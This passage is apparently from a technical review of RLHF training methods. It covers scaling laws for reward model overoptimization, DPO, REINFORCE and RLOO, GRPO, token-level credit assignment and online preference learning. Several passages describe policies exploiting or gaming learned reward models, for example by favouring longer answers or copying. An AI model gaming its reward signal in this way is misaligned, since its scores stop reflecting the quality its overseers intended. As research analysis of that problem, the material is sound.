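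For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7 nats, and is back to zero at 55 nats. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Larger proxies therefore allowed more training before the score declined, and the score reached a higher peak. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

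Gao and colleagues suggest two causes. One is noise in the proxy's scores. A response with a very high score is probably good, but noise has probably raised its score too. If the noise has half the variance of true quality, and both follow a bell curve, a response that scores 3 points above the mean has a true quality only 2 points above it on average. This noise makes the gains smaller than predicted but can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where length helps.

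They also studied best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This method needs no training, and for a similar gain it stays much closer to the original model, measured by KL divergence, than reinforcement learning does. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different methods, though it is useful for tracking how far a single method has moved from the original model.

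Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised policies' proxy scores at a given KL divergence but not their gold scores. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start, so the penalty had the same effect on it as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They used no penalty in their other runs.

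They also used their formula to estimate what refreshing the reward model would achieve. Suppose training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d (α − β log d) + β d log k

The last term is the gain from refreshing. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to 55 nats gained nothing, but two rounds over the same distance would gain 2.56, nearly twice the best result from a single run. The calculation rests on untested assumptions, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. It still shows why Anthropic's weekly rounds could have helped.

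The main limitation of these experiments is that they use a gold reward model in place of human labelers. They therefore miss the errors people make when labeling, such as preferring answers that only look correct, although they do capture the errors a reward model makes in learning from labels.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these measurements to methods that adjust a language model directly on comparisons, without training a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid overoptimization. A correction for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

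Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to fit neatly. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

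where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Moving farther from the reference is no help when the labels contain too little information, and more labels are no help to a policy that has to stay close. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of movement.

They varied M, the number of comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments used synthetic labels, and they used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, not trained policies.

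### Why freezing worked for language models

After a frozen reward model failed in Pong, Christiano and colleagues concluded that feedback must continue throughout training. Frozen reward models failed again in 2018, in three of nine Atari games. But in 2020 OpenAI froze its reward models during training and got its best summaries up to then.

The KL penalty may partly explain why a frozen reward model was enough, since the Atari agents had no such penalty. But the GPT-2 policies of 2019 did have one, and online feedback still beat offline feedback on summaries. Although the runs were noisy and the labels rushed, this is evidence that a penalty alone doesn't make online feedback unnecessary. Gao and colleagues' policies also improved for some time without a penalty. If the penalty helps mainly by limiting how far the policy moves, stopping training early would have the same effect.

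Careful labeling probably explains much of the improvement over 2019, when labelers had rewarded copying. It can't explain why freezing the reward model failed in the games, because both Atari experiments used synthetic labels that agreed with the game's score and so contained no mistakes. Anthropic's assistant also didn't depend on especially consistent labels, since the company's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

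The reward model of 2019 had 774 million parameters, and the largest one that trained a policy in 2020 had 6.7 billion. Larger reward models delay overoptimization, as the falling β in Gao and colleagues' experiments shows, but they don't prevent it. The policy that wrote about the "28yo dude" had trained against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters. A reward model can also be much smaller than the policy it trains. InstructGPT's largest policy was 29 times the size of its reward model.

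A strong starting policy explains more of the difference. A supervised summarizer already writes both good and bad summaries, whereas a random Pong policy rarely wins a point. The GPT-2 results fit this explanation, since offline feedback did worse than online feedback only on summaries, which the original model wrote poorly. But a better starting policy does not make the reward model harder to exploit. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score started higher but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

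Training in 2020 changed the policy only a little, though it took nearly as many actions as an Atari run (a million summaries of up to 48 tokens, compared with 50 million actions). At 18 nats, the trained policy makes a typical 48-token summary more probable than the reference model does by a factor of only about 1.5 per token. A Pong policy that started with an even chance of moving up or down and ended up certain of every move would add 0.69 nats per decision, so it would pass 18 nats in 26 decisions, less than two seconds of play.

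The two kinds of "fixed" feedback also differed in what people had judged. In the Pong test, every label concerned play from the beginning of training. In the 2020 project, about 14,700 of the 64,832 comparisons, nearly a quarter, included a summary from a policy already trained against an earlier reward model. Over 8,000 of these came from two such policies, one of which was 19 nats from the reference, slightly farther than either final policy. The last reward model had therefore been trained on labels for text about as far from the reference as the final policies would go. The reward models frozen in 2018 had also been trained on skilled play, but each new agent started from scratch and had many chances to find errors that the original agent had never exploited.

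The most plausible explanation combines a good starting policy, training that kept the policy close to it, and labels on outputs similar to those the policy would later produce. None of these studies varied the three separately. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, which suggests that labels on outputs from policies trained with reinforcement learning may be less important than the other two factors.

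## 2023 to 2025: Treating a whole response as one action

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's training environment as a bandit, which treats a whole response as one action, but their software treated each token as a separate action. Both approaches give the same average update when a policy trains on its own fresh responses. From 2023, researchers used this equivalence to remove parts of the method that Atari agents had needed, and some concluded that little reinforcement learning was left.

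### One gradient, two descriptions

A policy gradient method changes the network's weights in the direction that raises the average reward. If a response y to a prompt x earns the reward R(y), the response-level version of this direction is

average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that makes y more likely. A response with a reward of 4 pushes four times as hard as one with a reward of 1.

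The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. For a response of two tokens, the direction becomes

average of [R(y) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x) + R(y) × ∇ log π(y₂ | x, y₁)]

The token-level description treats y₁ and y₂ as two actions and multiplies each action's term by the discounted reward that follows it. If the only reward arrives after the last token and the discount factor is 1, the reward that follows each token is R(y). The two formulas are then identical, and this holds for any number of tokens.

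Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, reaches this result by starting instead from the general policy gradient for a Markov decision process. Because the next state is always the old text plus the new token, the gradient simplifies to a single term for the whole response. Cai also points out that machine translation researchers treated a translated sentence as one action before large language models existed.

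As an example, suppose a prompt asks for a two-word greeting and the policy starts with even odds at each word.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good morning | 0.25 | 4 |
| Good grief | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hello there | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hello again | 0.25 | 1 |

Let one adjustable number set the odds of "Good" against "Hello" through the logistic function. At even odds, the ∇ log π term for this number is +0.5 when the policy says "Good" and −0.5 when it says "Hello". The response-level update is

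0.25 × (4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.25

At the token level, "Good" leads to an average reward of 2 and "Hello" to an average of 1, so the update is

0.5 × 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

Although the averages agree, the updates from a single sample can be quite different. If the policy writes "Good grief" and receives a reward of 0, a response-level method can subtract the overall average of 1.5 and give both words a weight of −1.5, which makes both less likely. With an exact value function, a token-level method gives "Good" a weight of +0.5, because that word raised the expected reward from 1.5 to 2, and gives "grief" a weight of −2, because it lowered the expected reward from 2 to 0.

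The response-level method eventually reaches the same result for "Good". "Morning" and "grief" each follow half the time, with weights of +2.5 and −1.5, so the average weight is +0.5. The method needs more samples to average out the noise, but it doesn't need a value function. Subtracting a baseline such as 1.5 reduces the noise without changing the average update, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the word chosen. This works because the probabilities must add up to 1, so changing every word's weight by the same amount has no effect on average.

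The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the difference is small in code. A response-level program computes one advantage for each response and copies it to every token in that response. Many programs mix the two approaches, using a response-level advantage with a KL penalty on each token.

### What breaks the equivalence

The match depends on a single final reward, no discounting and no outside influence on the text. Relaxing these conditions has different effects.

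The mildest change is to add intermediate rewards. If the word "Good" earned its own reward, a method that used only the final score would train toward the wrong total. Adding up all the rewards in a response fixes this and makes the average updates match again. Software can likewise apply the KL penalty token by token or subtract its total from the final score. But with intermediate rewards, a token-level method can assign credit more precisely, because it doesn't have to credit the second word for a reward that arrived before it.

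Discounting changes the average update, making it smaller for early tokens relative to later ones. With a discount factor of 0.5, the update for the first word of the greeting falls from 0.25 to 0.125, while the update for the choice between "morning" and "grief" stays at 0.5. If responses vary in length, discounting also makes a good long response worth less than an equally good short one.

Replies from another party create a more basic problem. Suppose a user speaks between the policy's first word and its second. The policy gradient can still be calculated from complete exchanges, because the user's probabilities don't depend on the policy's weights. But the policy can no longer choose the whole exchange as one action, only how to continue after each possible reply. Training also needs a source of replies as well as a dataset of prompts. The formula for the best policy fails, for the same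 reason that it fails in a game with a coin toss. In ordinary preference fine-tuning, the next prompt doesn't depend on the last response. Cai describes this as the main difference from full reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to find actions that lead to rewarding situations.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) considers a problem in large training systems, where the policy that generates responses can differ slightly from the one being trained. This happens when the samples are a few updates old, or when separate programs for generating text and for training compute slightly different probabilities. The usual remedy is to weight each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For a whole response, this ratio is the product of all the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the new policy, the response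 gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such samples can dominate the update.

Separate ratios for each token avoid these extremes, but they correct only for the choice of token, not for how often the policy reaches that point in the text. Suppose the old policy generated "Good" half the time and the new one generates it 80% of the time. The token-level formula still weights the choice between "morning" and "grief" by 0.5 instead of 0.8. PPO doesn't correct this error, but limits it by keeping policy changes small.

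### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β) and divides by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

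where π is now the best policy for the reward r, and ρ is the reference model. Anyone who knows the best policy can therefore recover the reward, apart from the term with Z(x). That term is impossible to calculate in practice because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B to the same prompt, the difference is

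h = β log [π(A | x) / ρ(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / ρ(B | x)]

and Z(x) has disappeared. The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is 1 / [1 + exp(−h)], so the loss for the pair is

loss = −log (1 / [1 + exp(−h)])

Earlier systems trained the reward model with this same loss, but here the policy's own probabilities replace the reward model's scores. Minimizing it over a dataset of comparisons trains the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues called the method direct preference optimization (DPO).

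The formula recovers the correct reward difference in the three-response example from the GPT-2 section. In that example, β was 1, response A had a reward of 0, and response C had a reward of 3. The best policy raised C's probability from 0.05 to 0.42 and lowered A's from 0.70 to 0.29. The difference log(0.42 / 0.05) − log(0.29 / 0.70) is 3.0, the gap between the two rewards.

When training begins, the policy equals the reference model, so h is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response ten times as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely. Then h is 0.1 × (2.30 + 0.69), or 0.30, the predicted probability rises to 57% and the loss falls to 0.55. Each update raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the policy still gives to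 the wrong order, which falls from 0.5 to 0.43 in this example. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function and PPO. It also removes sampling, so the policy generates no responses during training. It still needs the reference model and a set of human comparisons. In principle, the policy can still express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. But the derivation assumes an ideal policy fitted to unlimited data. With a limited set of comparisons, DPO and a separate reward model can generalize differently to responses that nobody compared.

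In a test with GPT-2 and movie reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the methods could be compared at the same KL divergence. Across 22 training runs, DPO got the highest reward at every divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Since both methods aim at the same optimum, PPO must have failed to reach it, much as it had fallen short of the estimated best score in 2019.

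For summaries, the team reused the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. In a smaller study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% when they didn't, so the instructions could change which method won. These results support DPO as a simple method that roughly matches PPO on summaries. For dialogue, the researchers had no good PPO policy to compare with, and none of their models had more than about 6 billion parameters.

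### Back to Basics

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) kept the reward model and the sampling but removed other parts of PPO. They argued that PPO was designed for policies that start from random behavior and can collapse after a single large update. A language model already trained on ordinary text and example answers puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they expected its updates to be less noisy and less likely to cause a collapse.

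They first tested PPO's parts separately. PPO has a setting, λ, that determines how much its advantage estimates rely on the value function. At λ = 0, the credit for a token depends on how the value estimate changes from one token to the next. At λ = 1, it depends on the reward the response received, and the value function is only a baseline. Lower values reduce noise but pass on the value function's errors. In their experiments, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and training went slightly better without it.

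They then treated the response as one action and used REINFORCE, a policy gradient method from 1992. It multiplies ∇ log π for the response by the response's reward minus a baseline, which here is the average of all rewards so far in training. An improved version, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), samples several responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the others. If four greetings score 4, 0, 1 and 1, the best has a baseline of (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 and an advantage of 3.33, while the worst has a baseline of 2 and an advantage of −2. This comparison replaces the value network, so there is one less large network to train and keep in memory.

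The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which GPT-4 preferred each method's response to the one in the dataset. The summaries and the first dialogue test used Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the second dialogue test used Llama, with 7 billion.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
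| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The second and third rows give the most direct comparison of the token-level and response-level descriptions. Their results differ by only 0.3 to 3 points, as expected if both methods follow the same gradient on average. The larger gains come from removing PPO's reliance on value estimates and from comparing several responses to the same prompt. These results fit Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion that modeling partial responses is unnecessary, but they don't show that modeling them is harmful.

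PPO's very low score with Llama may partly reflect the length of its responses, which averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four samples and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, and responses this short may also mean that the PPO run went badly. RLOO with four samples also takes more computation, because it generates four responses for every prompt. Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgments against people's or study overoptimization, so their results don't show whether the methods that raised the reward most would also be the first to exploit the reward model.

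RLOO is closely related to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used to train its reasoning model R1. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Han and Hu show that a version without such divisions is the same as RLOO apart from a constant factor. For the four greetings, that factor is three-quarters, so the best one gets an advantage of 2.5 instead of RLOO's 3.33.

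### Why the Atari agents needed the missing parts

DPO's cancellation works because both responses are complete and answer the same prompt. Two Atari clips almost never begin in the same situation, and they usually stop in the middle of a game. A clip can look bad because it began in a bad position, or look good although it ends just before a disaster. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) extend DPO to sequences of actions and state that both sequences must start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. Their derivation also requires that an action taken in a given state always lead to the same next state. Contrastive preference learning, a related method they mention for general decision problems, uses a different model of human choices, in which people judge actions by how far they fall short of the best one available.

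Even if DPO's formula applied to Atari, training without new samples would be a problem. An Atari agent began with random moves, and the only way to get clips of better play was to let it improve and play again. The Pong agent trained on a frozen reward model had this problem, because all the comparisons were of a beginner's play and included no winning shots. DPO on the same clips would also lack those examples, and its reference policy would be random play. DPO for language models, by contrast, can start from a model that already writes reasonable answers.

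The value network also mattered more in the games. The A2C update for Atari counted rewards only over the next third of a second and relied on the value network to estimate the rest, so without it the update would ignore all longer-term consequences. Waiting until the end of the episode and giving every move the same credit wasn't an option, because the 2017 agents trained on one endless episode. Even if each game had been a separate episode, thousands of moves, good and bad, would have shared a single result that also depended on luck and the opponent.

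de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Without Critics?*, tested this on five classic control tasks, with ten runs for each configuration. They compared PPO with GRPO and with several other methods that replace the value network with a simple baseline. PPO did much better on every task except CartPole, a short task in which a cart balances a pole. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, none of the methods without a value network learned anything with a discount factor of 1. The researchers attribute this to the lack of early endings. In the other tasks, an episode can end early, which separates successful attempts from failures even without a value function.

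The methods compared differed in more than the value network. PPO used a discount factor of 0.99 and updated the policy after every 128 steps, while the other methods waited for whole episodes. The groups for GRPO also consisted of episodes run in parallel, not several attempts from the same starting point. Getting such attempts is part of the difficulty of moving GRPO to control tasks, because restarting a game from the same position requires a simulator that allows it, while a language model can easily sample several responses to one prompt.

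Clipping also matters more in the control tasks. In the original PPO paper's robot experiments, scores fell sharply without clipping or some other restraint on policy updates. The small effect of clipping in *Back to Basics* therefore reflects fine-tuning a pretrained model more than policy gradients in general.

### Three arguments that little is left

The success of these simpler methods led some researchers to argue that preference fine-tuning barely uses reinforcement learning, though they pointed to different features of the training.

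*RLHF without RL*, Panchenko's essay for ICLR Blogposts, appeared a few months after DPO. It describes RLHF as, at best, reinforcement learning with a single step and an immediate reward, which makes it a contextual bandit. Its stronger argument is that the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF brings in no outside information. A game-playing agent learns new things from its environment, such as how an opponent responds. In RLHF, the policy writes the responses and an already trained reward model scores them, so the only outside information is in the human comparisons, all of which are available before reinforcement learning starts. Panchenko therefore finds it unsurprising that supervised learning can do the same job, but makes an exception for training with a real environment, such as tool use or robotics.

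This is correct for a frozen reward model, but it leaves out the work of finding good responses. The rules of chess determine the best move, yet finding it takes a long search. Similarly, a reward model's score for an unwritten response is already determined, but nobody knows it until a policy writes the response and the software scores it. Sampling can therefore be useful even when it adds no outside information. When people judge the new policy's responses between runs, as they did at Anthropic in 2022, sampling also determines what new information they provide.

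Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, objected to the reward itself in August 2024. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes his thought experiment about AlphaGo, which had trained by playing games and maximizing its wins. In the thought experiment, people instead compare pairs of Go positions and say which they like better. After about 100,000 comparisons, a reward model could imitate their impressions, and AlphaGo could train to reach positions that the model scores highly. Karpathy expected this to go badly because the impressions could be misleading and AlphaGo would learn to exploit the reward model.

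In an excerpt published by Willison (2024), Karpathy calls a language model's reward model "just a vibe check" and says that the policy will learn to game it if training goes on for long. He adds that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale, because it is hard to define an objective reward for tasks such as summarizing an article or telling a joke.

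The warning about long training agrees with the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. But Karpathy's objection applies equally to the Atari agents that learned from human comparisons, even though they faced thousands of linked decisions and outside dynamics. A model that solves a math puzzle without using tools is the reverse case, because it has a real measure of success but still writes one response and gets one reward at the end. Karpathy's objection and Panchenko's are therefore independent. The reverse case became common soon afterward. In a review of 2025 excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described reinforcement learning from automatically checked rewards, such as those for correct answers to math and code puzzles, as a major new stage of training.

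In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) examined two assumptions behind this kind of training, that the state consists only of the prompt and the policy's past actions, and that the final reward is spread evenly over the tokens. They argue that under these assumptions GRPO comes close to repeatedly generating answers, checking them and fine-tuning on the results. If two of five answers to a question are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect by raising the probability of the correct answers and lowering that of the wrong ones, with a fixed weight for each group.

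They tested this on school math problems and a number puzzle called Countdown, using Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. On the math problems, GRPO and fine-tuning on both correct and wrong answers reached nearly identical accuracy, around 65% for the smaller model and 85% for the larger. On Countdown, their results varied more but were still similar. Training only on wrong answers worked for the math problems but did much worse on Countdown. The team had the resources for only two runs of each experiment, and the models were small.

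The fine-tuning in this experiment is hard to distinguish from reinforcement learning. The current policy generates new answers throughout training, and the update makes good ones more likely and bad ones less likely, as in REINFORCE. The results therefore show that GRPO's exact weights and clipping mattered little on these tasks. They don't show that a fixed set of worked examples would have been enough. They also don't support the paper's suggestion that this training may only bring out abilities the model already had. The equivalence covers only how to calculate an update, so it can't establish how much a model can learn over many updates.

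Spreading credit evenly, by giving every token the full advantage, produces the correct average gradient when there is one final reward and no discounting. GRPO departs from this gradient because it also divides each response's advantage by the response's length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a 100-token one, which favors long wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues found that incorrect answers accounted for most of the growth in length during training on Countdown. They take this as evidence that longer answers need not indicate better reasoning.

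### Reading the policy as a value function

The token choices in a response are still sequential, because "Good" has to come before either "morning" or "grief" can follow. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, show that a policy trained with DPO can also be read one token at a time. DPO's reward for a response contains the logarithm of its probability, which is a sum over tokens, so each token has a share:

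credit of a token = β log [π(token | text so far) / ρ(token | text so far)]

For the best policy, this credit equals any reward the token earns immediately plus the change in value it causes. The credit is therefore an advantage, which PPO estimates with a separate value network. In this reading, the numbers from which a language model computes its token probabilities serve as Q-values, like those in the deep Q-learning agents of 2018, though the model samples its actions instead of always taking the one with the highest Q-value. The value here accounts for the KL penalty and the better choices that the best policy will make later.

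The greeting example shows that this token-level credit can come entirely from rewards for whole responses. With β equal to 1 and the even odds as the reference, the best policy begins with "Good" 91% of the time and then follows it with "morning" 98% of the time. The value is 2.73 before the first word and 3.33 after "Good". The credit is +0.60 for "Good", +0.67 for "morning" and −3.33 for "grief". "Good" therefore gets positive credit even in the bad response, where only "grief" gets negative credit.

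This result follows from the rules of probability. Any set of probabilities for whole responses also determines the probability of each next token, so the token-level and response-level readings describe the same policy. We can't tell from the mathematics how accurate the credits are in a real model, which is trained on only a limited number of comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on the Reddit comparisons. One test used a post by someone who had mentioned a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 in a job interview and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. They took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and colored each token by its credit. The tokens with the errors stood out, while the credits for the rest of the summary changed little. The second error was visible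 even though it followed the first.

The labels covered only complete summaries, so the model did learn something about which parts of a summary matter. But the evidence is a few examples that the researchers describe as qualitative. They didn't count how often the model assigned credit to the right words, and a token that contradicts the post is one of the easiest things to detect. A harder test would be assigning credit to an early choice that causes trouble only many tokens later. That would be closer to the problem in Seaquest, where the submarine has to start rising well before its air runs out.

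Their other experiment used beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. If the policy's probabilities contain value estimates, this amounts to searching for responses with high reward. On 256 test posts, keeping five partial responses raised the win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which the researchers interpret as overoptimization.

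The token-level reading predicts this gain, but the gain is not strong evidence for that reading. Beam search can also improve the output of language models without preference training, and the reported results cover only models trained with DPO. A stronger test would apply the same search to the reference model and compare the gains. The decline with more candidates suggests that the value estimates are reliable only for responses similar to those the policy would normally write.

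Later papers question whether labels for whole responses are enough to learn good token-level credit. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) accepts the theory but notes that the training data contain no preferences between partial responses. Separate value networks have a similar problem. According to *S2T-RLHF* (2026), when the value estimates are small compared with the final reward, nearly all the tokens in a response get credit with the same sign. Training on a good response then makes even its weak passages more likely, and only comparisons across many responses can correct this.

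## 2023 to 2026: Whether preference fine-tuning needs new comparisons and exploration

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, a restriction similar to the one under which the Pong agents of 2017 failed. Many methods lie between fixed data and continuous human feedback, and researchers call most of them "online". The word covers three different things:

- Sampling from the current policy: the model in training writes the responses it trains on. A frozen reward model can score them, so this need not involve any new judgments.
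- Collecting new comparisons: a person, or an AI model that brings in outside information, judges the policy's latest responses.
- Seeking unfamiliar responses: the algorithm favors responses whose quality is still uncertain over those that look best so far.

The 2017 Atari system did all three. For the third, it picked pairs of clips on which its reward networks disagreed. Studies of language models usually vary only one or two of these. *Humanline* (2025), for example, counts training as online if a learned reward model scores the policy's own samples, even if no person sees them.

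### Sampling without new comparisons

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* varies only the sampling. It examines why training a reward model and then a policy works better than DPO when both methods start from the same comparisons. This is puzzling because, as Panchenko had argued, a frozen reward model adds no outside information. The paper even proves that under ideal conditions the two methods give the same result, whichever responses the comparisons cover. The main conditions are that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and that training finds the exact optimum at each stage.

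In practice, the results differed. The experiments used the Reddit summary comparisons and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Offline DPO trained directly on the human comparisons. Online DPO first used them to train a reward model. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for the DPO loss. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones, over three runs.

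| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With the smaller model, online DPO scored 6.4 points higher than offline DPO after the same number of updates. Training the offline DPO model further with a round of online DPO added 9.6 points, while a second pass over the original pairs added 2.5. Fresh samples therefore helped even without new information. *Humanline* reports that PPO performs much like offline DPO when trained on static data, which also suggests that fresh samples matter more than the choice of loss.

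*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* attributes the gain to a "generation-verification gap", meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, just as checking a completed sudoku is simpler than solving it. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. The first stage of training therefore finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the comparisons. The second stage finds the best policy for that function, so the search is limited to policies that are best for some simple reward function. DPO has to search among all the policies its network can represent, with no more data. The paper proves that DPO would match the two-stage method if its search had the same limit, but identifies no other way to impose it.

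If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, a small network should be able to judge them. In best-of-n tests, reward models much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as ones its size. Using a much larger reward model did not clearly improve the results, but using a larger policy did.

Two further experiments tried to remove the gap in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. The first limited summaries to two words. In the extreme case, where the model makes only one choice, anyone who knows the rewards can calculate the best policy directly, so writing should be no harder than judging. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs, the judgments and the reference summaries. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%.

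The second experiment made judging harder. It scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words they share, in order, with a human-written summary that the model is never given. A network that judged perfectly by this standard would have to contain the human summaries, and could then copy them out. The offline DPO model scored 0.354, a round of online DPO left it at 0.352, and a second offline pass brought it to 0.358.

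Both results fit the prediction, but the second has a simpler explanation. A reward model can't predict ROUGE-L well without seeing the human summary, and training on inaccurate scores is unlikely to help under any theory. The two-word test is better evidence, although it also replaced people's judgments with GPT-4o's. Other experiments provided evidence against five rival explanations, including easier optimization and better control of the distance from the reference model, but could not rule out that they contributed.

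The two-word result also shows a limit of treating a response as one action. The average gradient is the same as when each token is treated as an action, but learning to compose a long response is harder than learning to choose a short one.

### What new comparisons add

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, changed the sampling and the comparisons together. They argue that standard offline methods are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the comparisons cover all possible responses evenly, which no real dataset does. In their iterative version of DPO, the current policy writes responses, a person or an external reward model judges them, and DPO trains the policy again with the original model as the reference. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they reached a win rate of 34.79% on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark that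 compares a model's answers with reference answers. Their methods clearly outperformed offline DPO, but this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the new judgments and how much from the sampling.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for collecting comparisons in rounds. As the policy improves, its samples include more good responses, so the next comparisons are more informative about the choices that still matter. If all the comparisons are between the original model's responses, the number needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the remaining error, so halving the error takes four times as many. The paper proves that DPO with samples from the updated policy has an exponential advantage over this, provided each batch is large enough.

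However, a model's own samples are not always the best training data. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that their benefit varied from model to model. It proposes that diverse responses help most early in preference training, and high-quality ones later.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, came closer to isolating the value of new comparisons. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind in four ways. All four used a reward model and trained on fresh samples from the current policy, so they differed mainly in which responses the judge compared:

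- Offline: the judge compares only responses from the original model.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 comparisons, a newly trained policy takes over writing the responses. The reward model and the policy then retrain from their starting points on all the data so far.
- Online: both networks get a small update after every 64 comparisons, and the updated policy writes the next responses.
- Information-directed: the same as online, except that the software picks the pairs whose comparison should be most informative.

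The other three did much better than the offline version. The information-directed version matched the offline version trained on 200,000 comparisons while using fewer than 20,000. Asghari and colleagues project that it could match a billion offline comparisons with a million of its own, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

The versions also differed in how they updated the policy. In these methods, the training signal for a response is the predicted probability that it beats another response, minus one half. Only the online versions added a small positive constant to every signal. Earlier online algorithms had improved for a while and then collapsed, and adding the constant prevented this.

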